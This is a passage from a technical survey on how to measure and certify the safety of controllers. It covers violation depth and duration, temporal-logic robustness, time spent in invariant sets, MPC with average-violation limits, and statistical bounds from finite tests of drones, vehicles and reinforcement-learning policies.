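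| Test | Controller | Mean minimum h | Approximate depth | Time with h < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Adaptive, constant disturbance model | −0.02 m² | 0.3 cm | 91.8% |
| Simulation | Adaptive, untuned gain | −0.73 m² | 12 cm | 94.1% |
| Drone | Adaptive, position-based disturbance model | −0.11 m² | 6 cm | 53.14% |
| Drone | Neural Barriers, learning from about 4 s | −0.23 m² | 12 cm | 1.43% |
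| Drone | Neural Barriers, learning from about 20 s | −0.01 m² | 0.5 cm | 0.38% |

The two simulated controllers look equally bad by time in violation, but one went about 40 times as deep as the other. On the real drone, depth and duration rank the first two controllers in opposite orders. The older adaptive controller spent about 80 seconds of a 150-second flight inside the forbidden distance. The version of Neural Barriers that began learning after about four seconds spent only about two seconds there but went twice as deep. Waiting for more data before starting to learn improved both depth and duration. The time fraction doesn't show whether the two seconds were one long incursion or twenty short ones, but the duration of the longest violation would.

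The average distance is meant to show when a controller is too cautious. In the same simulation, a robust controller that prepares for the worst disturbance never violated the constraint but stayed 1.61 metres from the obstacle on average. The online version of Neural Barriers also had no violations and averaged 0.16 metres.

Averaging the minimum margin over runs can hide violations. In the drone test, the robust controller has a mean minimum h of +0.02, although h was negative for 0.06% of the time. At least one flight must have crossed into the forbidden region while the others stayed far enough out to pull the mean above zero. Averaging the depth alone avoids this:

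mean depth = (1/M) Σⱼ max(0, −mⱼ)

This is zero only if no run had a violation. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* prevents a similar cancellation in training. If the method constrained only the average value of a barrier condition, states that satisfy the condition by a wide margin could offset states that break it. The paper therefore averages max(0, C), where C is positive when a state breaks the condition, so states that satisfy it contribute zero.

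### What a value of h means

The table needs a separate column for depth because Pan and colleagues define h as r² − D², where r is the distance to the obstacle's centre and D is the safety distance, so h is in square metres. The robot is too close by D − √(D² + h), which depends on D as well as h. When h is −0.23, the robot is 12 centimetres too close if D is 1 metre, as in the drone test, but only 4 centimetres too close if D is 3 metres, as in the simulation.

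Unless the designer builds h from a physical quantity such as distance, it has no natural unit. Multiplying h by 1,000 makes every violation, and so the minimum of h, 1,000 times as deep. It doesn't change the sign of h, which states are unsafe, the fraction of time in violation or the length of the longest violation. This matters most when h is a neural network, because its scale is a by-product of training. A minimum of −0.5 for one learned barrier function and −0.1 for another doesn't show which system had the worse violation. A learned h can also be negative in states the designer allows, for instance because the system can no longer avoid an unsafe state from there. The time with h < 0 is then longer than the unsafe time.

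When several requirements are combined by taking the smallest margin, the result again depends on the units. Suppose a car is 0.1 metres over the lane line and 0.5 metres per second over the speed limit. The margins are −0.1 and −0.5, so speeding appears to be the worse violation. With distance in centimetres, the lane margin is −10, and crossing the line appears worse. Dividing each margin by a reference amount makes them comparable, but the designer has to choose amounts that they consider equally serious.

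### Signal temporal logic

Some requirements concern timing as well as depth, such as "never stay outside the lane for more than two seconds". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines conditions on the state with "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. A trajectory then gets a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the condition h ≥ 0 at time t, ρ is simply h(x(t)). The other values follow from it:

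- "not φ": −ρ(φ, t)
- "φ and ψ": min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- "φ or ψ": max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- "always φ between a and b": the minimum of ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b
- "eventually φ between a and b": the maximum of ρ(φ, s) over the same window

The robustness of "always h ≥ 0" over a whole run is therefore the minimum margin m. The two-second rule becomes "always, within the next two seconds, h ≥ 0", and its robustness is

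ρ = min over t in [0, T − 2] of ( max over s in [t, t + 2] of h(x(s)) )

If controller B from the earlier example returns well inside its lane after each one-second excursion, every two-second window contains a moment with h > 0, and B satisfies the rule in all 100 runs. It therefore scores 100% on this requirement, although its run safety rate was 0%. Controller A violates the rule in two runs, so it scores 98% on both measures.

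The rule limits how long each violation can last but not the total time in violation, so a car that repeatedly spends 1.9 seconds outside the lane and 0.1 seconds inside it passes. Robustness also depends on a single critical moment, so under "always h ≥ 0" a run with fifty excursions of 5 centimetres gets the same value as a run with one such excursion.

The meaning of a robustness value also depends on whether it describes the planned or the executed trajectory. Eappen and colleagues use robustness to select plans before the agents move. Their planner generates eight candidate plans at a time, keeps the one with the highest robustness, and redraws up to 40 times until each agent's value is above a small positive threshold. A positive value certifies the plan, but the agents still have to follow it while avoiding one another. With 32 agents, most of the remaining failures were collisions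 during execution, and the plans themselves rarely failed.

### When a brief, shallow violation matters

If h < 0 means physical contact, a violation one millimetre deep may already be a crash. Depth and duration then mean little, and the per-run or per-agent safety rate, together with the speed at impact, is a better summary.

For a comfort limit, by contrast, the useful figures are the depth and duration of violations. If a passenger car should keep its sideways acceleration below 2 metres per second squared, reaching 2.05 for a tenth of a second on one bend in a long drive is hardly a failure, but a run safety rate would score that drive the same as one spent at twice the limit. A temporal-logic rule can set how deep and how long a violation may be.

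Many safe sets lie between these cases because the designer has added a buffer around the thing to avoid. Entering the buffer does no damage, but it uses up room that the controller may need later, and the room needed depends on speed. Guo and colleagues account for this by adding a braking distance, v²/(2a), to the gap their constraint requires, where v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. With a = 4 metres per second squared, an agent closing at 1 metre per second needs an extra 12.5 centimetres, and one closing at 3 metres per second needs an extra 1.125 metres. Half a metre of extra room is enough for the first agent but too little for the second, so a depth based on distance alone would rate the two situations as equal.

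## The share of time spent inside an invariant set

Unlike a fixed buffer around an obstacle, a set of recoverable states takes speed into account. For a set C of this kind, the time fraction in the set is

F = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) is in C] dt

The share of time spent inside C, F, is calculated with the formula for R, replacing the states outside the unsafe set with C. If C is forward-invariant for the closed loop and the run starts inside C, F equals 1 by definition and needs no measurement. A value below 1 shows that some assumption failed, and what the value means depends on which one.

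### What a value below 1 measures

*The run started outside C.* If C is invariant, the state can enter it only once, so F depends only on how long that took and how long the run lasted. A car that enters after 6 seconds has F = 90% in a 60-second run and 99% in a 600-second run. Measuring F from the first entry removes this effect.

*C was only a learned candidate.* Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that numerical methods for computing large control-invariant sets typically rely on neural networks or other approximations, and that an approximate set is generally not control-invariant. Making the set smaller doesn't fix this. In the lane example with the 5-degree steering limit, the car can recover from every state within half a metre of the centre and within 5 degrees of straight ahead. But if it starts at the edge of that set with an outward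 heading, it must leave the set before it can turn back. For a candidate set, F measures how well the set contains the trajectories the tester happened to run.

When C is invariant for another controller, F measures how well the network substitutes for that controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests a network that approximates a model predictive controller, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first input, and plans again at the next step. The network cuts the mean computation time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. In 100 runs of 160 steps, including starts near the edges of an estimated invariant set, all 16,000 states stayed inside the estimated set, so F was 100%.

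*The model, the noise or the sampling differs from what the designer assumed.* In simulations by Pan and colleagues, one adaptive controller was designed for an unknown force that follows a fixed law, and it estimated the law's constants during the run. The robot never came too close to the obstacle when the force always pulled it closer or always pushed it away, but it was too close 42.5% of the time when the force alternated between the two. That percentage measures the effect of one particular mismatch, and a different disturbance would give a different number.

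With noise, a value below 1 may not contradict the guarantee. Pan and colleagues' own method relies on an error bound that they expect to hold only 60% of the time in these simulations. The robot never came too close under that method, but the guarantee did not rule this out.

### What it adds to the time-averaged safety rate

If C lies inside the safe set, F can't exceed R, and R − F is the share of time spent in the safe set but outside C. The system leaves C before any violation, so F can fall while R is still 100%. For the irrecoverable car in the lane example, this warning comes about 0.6 seconds before the car crosses the line.

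The obstacle test of Pan and colleagues has a similar gap. With its safety distance of 3 metres, h = r² − 9. The set their controllers are meant to keep invariant also requires ḣ + 3h ≥ 0, which limits how fast the robot may approach the obstacle. At r = 3.1 metres, this limit is about 0.3 metres per second. A robot approaching faster than this is outside the invariant set, even though h is still positive. The 42.5% counts only the time with h < 0, so the share of time outside the invariant set was at least that large.

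How serious an exit is depends on the size of C. If C contains every recoverable state, no input can prevent a violation after an exit, though a favorable disturbance might. If C is smaller, some exits are harmless. An extreme example is the set of a robot arm's resting positions, which is control-invariant because an arm at rest can stay at rest. For that set, F is the share of time the arm is still, so an arm that works all day scores close to 0.

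A tester can check for this problem by comparing C with the largest control-invariant set, if that set can be computed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simple wheeled vehicle at 5 metres per second. On a grid of 256 by 241 positions and headings, the learned set covered 98.18% of the points in a numerical approximation of the largest set. Because this figure is a share of states rather than time, a controller that drives close to the limits could still spend much of its time in the missing 1.82%.

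Lunardi and colleagues define sets that the system can leave safely. A set is "within-N-step" control-invariant if, from every state in it, some inputs bring the system back into the set within N steps without leaving the allowed states. With N = 10, the system could be inside the set at only one step in ten without ever committing a violation, so F would be 10% and R would be 100%.

### A two-state example

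Suppose a system is either inside C or outside it. At each step it leaves with probability a if it is inside, and returns with probability b if it is outside. In the long run exits and returns must balance, so the fraction π of time inside satisfies πa = (1 − π)b, which gives

π = b / (a + b)

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.101, or 99.0%. The chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, only about 37%. Other values of a and b give the same long-run fraction with very different chances of an unbroken run:

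| Leaving probability a | Return probability b | Long-run fraction inside | Mean excursion | Chance of 1,000 steps without leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 99.0% | 1 step | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 10 steps | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 100 steps | 90% |

Now let a = 0.001 and b = 0, so that the first exit is permanent. The system will leave sooner or later, so the long-run fraction is 0. Over a finite run that starts inside, the expected fraction is (1 − 0.999ᵀ)/(0.001·T), which can still look good:

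| Steps in the run | Expected fraction, b = 0.1 | Expected fraction, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

About 91% of the 100-step runs never leave C, whichever value b has. Those runs contain no information about whether the system can return after leaving, which determines the long-run fraction of time it spends in C.

### When one long run stands for many

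The occupation measure of a run assigns to every set A of states the share of time that the run spent in it:

μ(A) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) is in A] dt

F is μ(C), and R is the measure under μ of all states outside the unsafe set. Every metric that is a share of time can be computed from μ, but the order of events and the length of each excursion cannot.

The long-run average is the limit of μ(A) as T grows. A system is ergodic if, with probability one, this limit is the same for every run. One long enough run then gives the same answer as an average over many runs. The two-state chain is ergodic when a and b are both positive, because the chain can reach each state from the other. The run must be long compared with the time between exits, which averages 10,000 steps in the last row of the first table.

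Shi and Jones (2025) note in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* that, if violations are ergodic, limiting the chance of violation to 5% at every step implies that violations occur in at most 5% of steps in the long run.

This connection fails when runs can end in a crash. If a crash is the only permanent outcome, every run has a long-run fraction of 0%, but the fraction measured on a run that hasn't crashed yet is 100%. If there are two permanent outcomes, the long-run fraction itself differs between runs. For example, if 98% of a drone's flights end with the drone parked safely at its goal and 2% end in a crash, the long-run fraction is 100% for the flights that end safely and 0% for the rest. The average over flights is 98%, a value that no single flight has.

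The same thing happens without crashes if the closed loop has several attractors, which are sets of states that nearby trajectories settle into. A car might settle at the lane's centre from most starting points, but from a few it might end up driving parallel to the lane, two metres to the side. A single run shows only one of these behaviours, however long it lasts, so the tester needs runs from many starting points and should report how the fractions vary between them.

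### Controllers that limit the average violation rate

Some predictive controllers keep the share of time in violation below a limit while they operate. They usually plan with an explicit model instead of a learned policy, but the quantity they limit is 1 − R. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues designed one for linear systems with random disturbances in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2012). It counts the violations v in the first t steps and compares them with the number allowed, αt, where α is the permitted rate. The chance of a violation at the next step must then be at most

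β = max(α, min(1, α + αt − v))

With α = 0.2, each clean step adds 0.2 to the allowance αt − v and each violation subtracts 0.8, so four clean steps offset one violation. After 12 steps with two violations, the next step may have at most a 60% chance of violation. With only one violation in those 12 steps, that chance is unrestricted, and with three the limit is 20%.

While the running average is at or below α, the method keeps the average's expected value at the next step at or below α. If the average rises above α, it converges back with probability one. A stricter version keeps the average at or below α at every step, for every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

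Both versions still need an invariant set. The controller must always be able to bring the state back, so it keeps the state within nested sets from which it can. These sets may extend beyond the constraint set, so a run can spend 100% of its time in the largest set while violating the constraints 20% of the time. F is therefore a lower bound on R only when C lies inside the safe set.

The authors compared five controllers on one simulated run of 1,000 steps. Cost is relative to an optimal controller that ignores the constraint.

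| Requirement | Relative cost | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 49.4% |
| Average of 20%, in expectation | 2.45 | 19.9% |
| At most a 20% chance at each step, whatever the current state | 3.64 | 2.7% |
| Average never above 20% | 5.64 | 19.2% |
| No violations | 13.77 | 0% |

The controller with a 20% violation limit at each step violated the constraint far less often than allowed, because the limit had to hold from every state the system might reach. The controller whose average violation rate could never exceed 20% had seven times as many violations and still performed worse. Korda and colleagues explain that after a violation, this controller had to return well inside the constraint set to guarantee that it would meet the limit later. A higher violation rate therefore doesn't always improve performance.

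Shi and Jones dropped the assumption that the distribution of disturbances is known. Their controller plans for a wider range of disturbances after a violation and a narrower one after a clean step. On nearly the same test system, its cost was 12.9 with no violations allowed, 2.5 with a 10% limit and 1.2 with a 40% limit, so most of the reduction came from allowing the first 10%. These limits apply only in the long run. With the 10% limit, the running average violation rate peaked at 25% and was still 10.3% after 1,000 steps. The version that applies the limit at every step had a cost of 2.8, and its running average never went above 9.5%.

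Even if the share of violations so far must stay within a limit at every step, a controller can still commit many violations in a row after a long run without any. With a 5% limit, 50 consecutive violations can follow 950 steps without one. Fleming and Cannon, in *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, prevent this by applying the limit to every window of a fixed length. A 100-step window would then allow at most five violations in any 100 consecutive steps. Their method also caps how far the state may cross the constraint in each of those steps.

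The average can also account for the size of each violation. In *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013) replace the count with a loss that may grow with the size of the violation and can give old violations less weight. For buildings, the usual unit is the kelvin-hour, which is one degree outside the permitted temperature range for one hour. A limit of 5% of the time allows 8.4 hours of violation a week, which is 4.2 kelvin-hours if the room is half a degree too cold and 42 if it is five degrees too cold.

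Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set the violation budget in kelvin-hours. With one such budget in a simulated building, their controller used 31.9% less energy than the default controller and had 36.2% fewer kelvin-hours of violation. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, the average violation stayed close to or below the budget.

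### Returning within a fixed time

A guaranteed return time limits F from below. If a run of length T has n exits and each ends within τ seconds, then

F ≥ 1 − nτ/T

If a system leaves the invariant set six times an hour, for at most five seconds each time, the share of time it spends inside the set, F, is at least about 99.2%. The guarantee limits how long the system takes to return but not the number of exits, n, so the system could return on time and immediately leave again.

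Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) give a method for returning at a chosen time in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*. The state starts in violation, with h < 0. The designer draws a curve g(t) that rises from the initial value of h to zero at the chosen time t₁, and the controller picks inputs that satisfy

ḣ − ġ + κ(h − g) ≥ 0

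This keeps h at or above g, so the state returns to the set by t₁. If the controller keeps the left side at exactly zero, h follows g and the state returns at exactly t₁.

Earlier methods instead require h to rise at a rate of at least p(−h)^q, with q between 0 and 1. Starting from h₀, h then reaches zero in at most (−h₀)^(1−q) / (p(1 − q)) seconds, or 2 seconds for h₀ = −1, p = 1 and q = ½. This recovery curve has a fixed shape, so following it may require more than the actuators can deliver. Chen and colleagues choose the curve to suit the input limits. They apply the method to automated vehicles in a simulated roundabout. The vehicles often enter a new section already violating the condition for merging safely at its end, and the controller has to restore the condition before they get there.

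No method can guarantee that a system will return to the invariant set if the available control inputs can't bring it back. For example, a car one metre outside its lane and moving at 6 metres per second can't return within a tenth of a second, because it travels only 0.6 metres in that time.

With the multi-step sets of Lunardi and colleagues, the state remains allowed while it is outside the set, but being able to return does not guarantee that it will. An earlier version of their work assumed that the system could return from each state within N steps, though the number of steps could differ between states. They later found this assumption too weak for one of their controllers, which replans at every step and so can keep changing the state it is heading for, postponing the return indefinitely. The corrected proof requires a single number of steps, no larger than N, that works for every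 state in the set.

Since they can't verify this for a learned set, they add a fallback. While the main controller looks for a plan, a second processor computes a way to bring the robot to rest. The fallback keeps the robot safe as long as the robot can stop from every state in the learned set, the computation finishes in time and the model is accurate.

### Some violations or none

The best argument for accepting violations is that ruling them out raises the control cost. In the test by Korda and colleagues, the cost was more than five times as high as when violations were allowed 20% of the time on average. But the disturbances in that test were so strong that the unconstrained controller was in violation half the time, and the increase should be smaller in a system with weaker disturbances.

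As Wagner and colleagues argue, a positive limit suits gradual harm such as wear but not collisions. The system must also always be able to return to the set. Shi and Jones cite a European standard that permits indoor temperatures outside the comfort range for 5% of the time. Korda and colleagues mention delayed queries in data centres, and Fleming and Cannon mention fatigue in wind turbines.

A limit that applies only to the expected violation rate, as in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013), can allow permanent failures in some runs. A controller that leaves the set immediately and permanently in one run out of twenty, and never leaves it in the others, has an expected violation rate of 5%. It meets the same limit as a heating system that is slightly outside its temperature range for 5% of every day.

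Designers can limit the share of time a system spends outside an inner set, to which it can return, and allow no exits from the larger safe set around it. The 2013 method of Korda and colleagues has this structure, with a limit on the average loss and a separate cap that the loss may never exceed. For a robot near people, the inner boundary could be a comfortable distance from them and the outer boundary the distance it needs to stop.

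## What a finite test can show

The rates in the last three sections describe past runs, but testers usually want to predict future ones. A controller with no violations in 50 test runs has a run safety rate of 100%, but a controller that has a violation in one run out of 50 on average would produce the same result 36% of the time.

### Bounding the violation probability

Suppose each of n runs has the same unknown probability P of a violation, independently of the others, and k of them have one. The chance of seeing at most k violations is

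Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) Pʲ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. This chance falls as P rises. The exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of P at which it equals δ, the error rate the tester accepts. With any larger P, a record this good would turn up less often than δ. The lower bound comes from the chance of at least k violations in the same way, and a two-sided 95% interval uses δ = 2.5% at each end. Two violations in 100 runs, the record of controller A in the earlier example, give an interval from 0.24% to 7.0%.

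The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers repeated the whole test, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true P.

With no violations, only the term (1 − P)ⁿ remains, and the upper bound is

P_max = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 5% this is close to 3/n.

| Runs, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on P |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

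To show that a violation happens in at most one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs if none has a violation, and more if any does. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that showing with 90% confidence that P is at most 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten.

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 45 runs, sees a failure and continues to 77 has given the controller a second chance to pass, which the formula does not account for. Sequential tests, which suit monitoring during operation, correct for this. Repairing the controller and testing it again causes a similar problem. A controller with P = 5% completes 50 runs without failure 7.7% of the time, so if an engineer tests ten such versions, there is a 55% chance that at least one completes all its runs without failure. The simplest remedy is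 the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With ten tests, the bound after 50 runs without failure rises from 5.8% to 10.1%.

Other common intervals can fail when violations are rare. If no run has a violation, the textbook margin of 1.96 standard errors is zero. A bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the recorded runs at random many times, also has zero width because every resample contains only clean runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), which tests learned driving agents in simulation, notes that its bootstrap intervals have zero width when all the relevant runs end the same way. Wilson's interval avoids this problem but is approximate. For ten successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%, while the exact interval starts at 69%.

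According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials in the worst case. Comparing controllers also takes many trials. With 20 trials per controller, an observed 18-point difference in success rate still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse controller is better.

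### Time steps are not separate trials

The sample size n should be the number of runs, because time steps within a run are not independent trials. In the test of a network that approximates a predictive controller, all 16,000 recorded states lay inside the estimated invariant set. These states came from 100 runs, so the upper bound on the chance that a run leaves the set is 3.0%. Treating the states as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.019% on the chance that a state is outside the set.

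Successive steps are correlated because a system that is inside the set now will probably be inside it a moment later. In the two-state example, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the correlation between successive steps is ρ = 1 − a − b = 0.899, and between steps that are j apart it is ρʲ. If σ² is the variance of a single step's outcome, then over a long run the variance of the average is about

(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

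Independent steps would give σ²/n, so n correlated steps carry as much information about the average as

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 steps this effective sample size is about 53. The standard error of the time fraction is then 1.4 percentage points, where the formula for independent steps gives 0.3.

When a log has no violations, every entry is the same, so the tester can't estimate ρ from it or use ρ to calculate the effective sample size. In the two-state example, 37% of 1,000-step runs that start inside the set never leave it. A tester who applied the zero-failure rule to the steps of such a run would conclude that the system is outside less than 0.30% of the time, although the true long-run figure is 1.0%. The supposed 95% bound would therefore be wrong in at least 37% of tests that start inside the set.

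### Runs, agents and training seeds

Treating each whole run as one sample removes the need to know ρ. Runs are independent if each begins from a fresh random starting state with fresh noise, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. GS and colleagues reset their simulator this way before every episode.

A finite test can also bound time averages, such as the expected share of unsafe time. Each run contributes one number between 0 and 1, and by Hoeffding's inequality the average over n runs exceeds its expected value by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For 50 runs and δ = 5%, that margin is 17 percentage points. If none of the 50 runs had a violation, the expected share of unsafe time is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence, because it can't exceed P, the probability that a run has a violation.

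Runs are not independent if they share something that affects the outcome, such as a road layout. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests driving models with many queries drawn from 20 scenes. It resamples whole scenes to compute its confidence intervals, so that queries from one scene stay together. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about objects a robot has never handled, the relevant sample size is the number of objects.

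Agents in the same run share their surroundings, and a collision between two of them makes both unsafe. If the outcomes of any two agents in a run have correlation r, then M runs with N agents each give about as much information as MN/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents. For example, 96 runs with 1,024 agents each produce 98,304 outcomes, but with r = 0.1 they give only as much information as about 950 independent agents.

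The 96 runs in the GCBF+ tests are not fully independent either, because Zhang and colleagues used the same 32 sets of starting points for each of three trained controllers. If all three controllers tend to fail on the same hard layouts, the test is closer to 32 independent runs, and a record with no failures would give a bound of 8.9% instead of 3.1%. The team also ran 32 trials in which six real drones swapped places without a collision, which gives the same 8.9% bound if the trials were independent. Eight collision-free trials with static obstacles added give a weaker bound of 31%.

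The three controllers differ in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, distinguishes these seeds from rollout seeds, which set the starting conditions of a test. For S trained controllers with M runs each, the variance of the overall average is roughly

σ_between²/S + σ_within²/(SM)

More test runs shrink only the second term. The first term is irrelevant to a company about to deploy one particular network, but it can dominate when the claim is about the training method. Three seeds are very few for such a claim. Even if all three controllers turn out well, the 95% upper bound on the share of future controllers that turn out badly is 63%.

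### Twelve policies and 10,000 runs per setting

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a customer who can send observations to a supplier's controller and receive actions, but can't inspect the network. They trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PPO and TRPO ignore cost, while PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag add an adjustable penalty for it.

A run fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds 100. Counting both prevents a policy from passing by ending its episodes early. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting and certified a policy if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. Each policy faced nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise, including none, so they used a Bonferroni correction to make all nine bounds hold together with 90% confidence. Without noise, the upper bounds were:

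| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 99.3% | 81.8% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Car driving to a goal among hazards | 20.4% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 5.1% |
| Small robot driving to a goal among hazards | 11.3% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 3.3% |

Only two of the twelve policies passed. The TRPO-Lag car failed in 4.6% of its runs, which is below the threshold, but its bound was just above it. If the noise-free test had been the only one, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed.

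Noise changed the results far more than sampling error did. The small robot trained with TRPO-Lag failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. With Gaussian noise in its observations, at the higher of two levels, it failed in 67%, mostly because it no longer reached the goal. The same level of noise in its actions left the failure rate at 3.0%. Small bounded perturbations of observations and actions, which the paper calls adversarial, also had little effect, with failure rates between 2.7% and 3.1% in all nine settings. A certificate for one kind of noise therefore gives little information about safety under another.

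The cost threshold matters as much. Averaged over those nine bounded settings, the small robot's upper bound was 3.3% with the threshold at 100 and 47.5% with the threshold at 25, the limit used in training. A run that passes may still contain dozens of unsafe steps, so these bounds don't apply to the run safety rate.

The study also shows that a bound on an average can be very weak. The small robot's mean reward was 21.7, but the guaranteed lower bound on its average reward was −278, because the range assumed for the reward was 20,000 wide. The study used only one training seed per algorithm and task, so its results describe twelve networks and can't establish that TRPO-Lag is generally the best of the four methods.

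### What no interval covers

All these bounds apply only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. If conditions in deployment differ, the result could be wrong there even with unlimited testing.

*Starting states.* The docking controller described earlier was much less safe when started in the region to be certified than when started from a wider set of points. If no starting state is more than W times as likely in deployment as in testing, the violation probability in deployment is at most W times the one in testing. After 50 clean runs and with W = 10, the violation probability in deployment could still be as high as 58%. If deployment includes traffic or weather that never occurred in the test, W is infinite and the test gives no bound on that probability.

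Testing in a simulator can miss failures if the simulator is inaccurate. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car following another. They took a set of starting states that is safe if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated the car braking at only 3. About 0.85% of the starting states in the set led to a collision. A tester whose simulator assumed braking at 8 would have found no collisions, however many runs they made. Real trials avoid this problem, but *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that collecting enough of them for a tight interval is costly.

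After 50 clean runs of 100 seconds each, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 5.8% per run. If the risk per second is constant, the bound for an hour of operation, which is 36 such runs, is 88%. If the risk isn't constant, short runs may miss failures that happen later. For example, a car that never steers and leaves its lane only after 9.5 seconds would pass every shorter test.

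### Conformal prediction and scenario bounds

The binomial bound handles yes-or-no outcomes, while conformal prediction bounds a numerical outcome, such as a run's minimum margin, without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution. Suppose a tester records the minimum margin in 99 runs and then does one more run. If all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely, the new run is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it falls among the five lowest is 5%, so with at least 95% probability its margin is no smaller than the fifth smallest of the first 99.

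This probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the tester might have recorded. By the same argument, the chance that a 51st run has a smaller margin than all the first 50 is at most 1/51, or 2.0%. After 50 clean runs, the 95% bound on P is still 5.8%, not 2.0%.

Successive steps of one run, unlike independent runs under unchanged conditions, are generally not exchangeable. Pan and colleagues, who use conformal prediction to bound the error of a disturbance model while a robot moves, call exchangeability too strong an assumption for their data because the errors are correlated over time and the disturbance changes. They therefore weight recent errors more heavily. In simulation, the true disturbance lay within the predicted range 57% to 67% of the time for a model learned online, close to the 60% target. Coverage started lower and took about ten seconds of data to reach its designed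 level.

Even exact coverage at each step is much weaker than coverage over a whole run. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related would have to limit the chance of a miss to 0.005% per step to be 95% sure that the range holds at all 1,000 steps of a run. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19,999 calibration samples for that.

Scenario bounds apply when the designer has used the sampled cases to choose the design. Suppose the design has d adjustable numbers, the requirements are convex (any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), and the designer picks the best design that meets the requirements in all n independent samples. The upper bound on the chance that a new case violates the requirements comes from the binomial sum above, with d − 1 in place of k. With 100 samples, the bound is 3.0% for d = 1, which is the zero-failure rule, and 8.9% for d = 5,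 the same as for a test with four violations.

This bound is of little use for a neural network, which has thousands of weights or more and a nonconvex training problem. Testing the finished network on fresh runs is simpler, and the binomial bound then holds however the network was trained.

### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If p is the probability of a run under normal conditions and q its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight w = p/q, and the estimate is

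P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[run i fails]

Suppose a drone's position sensor drops out in one flight in 1,000, and a tenth of those flights end in a crash, so P is one in 10,000. A tester simulates 1,000 flights with the dropout rate raised to 50%. About 50 flights crash, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 14% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about half a million flights for the same precision.

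Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that, for the estimate to be right on average, the test must give some probability to every failure that can occur normally. A finite test can meet this condition and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose the drone also crashes in one in 10,000 flights with a working sensor, which doubles the true rate. The test includes only about 500 flights with a working sensor, so it has a 95% chance of missing this failure, which would leave the estimate near one in 10,000.

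The method is harder to use on long runs, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, and its variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances. Delecki and colleagues therefore train a network to choose disturbances based on the current state. For a simulated pendulum, all 200 ordinary runs were safe, while their method found failures in both directions.

Weighted outcomes no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply. Dietrich and colleagues keep the weights below a limit W_max by drawing a share of the samples from the normal distribution, and they prove that with probability at least 1 − β

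P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 W_max ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

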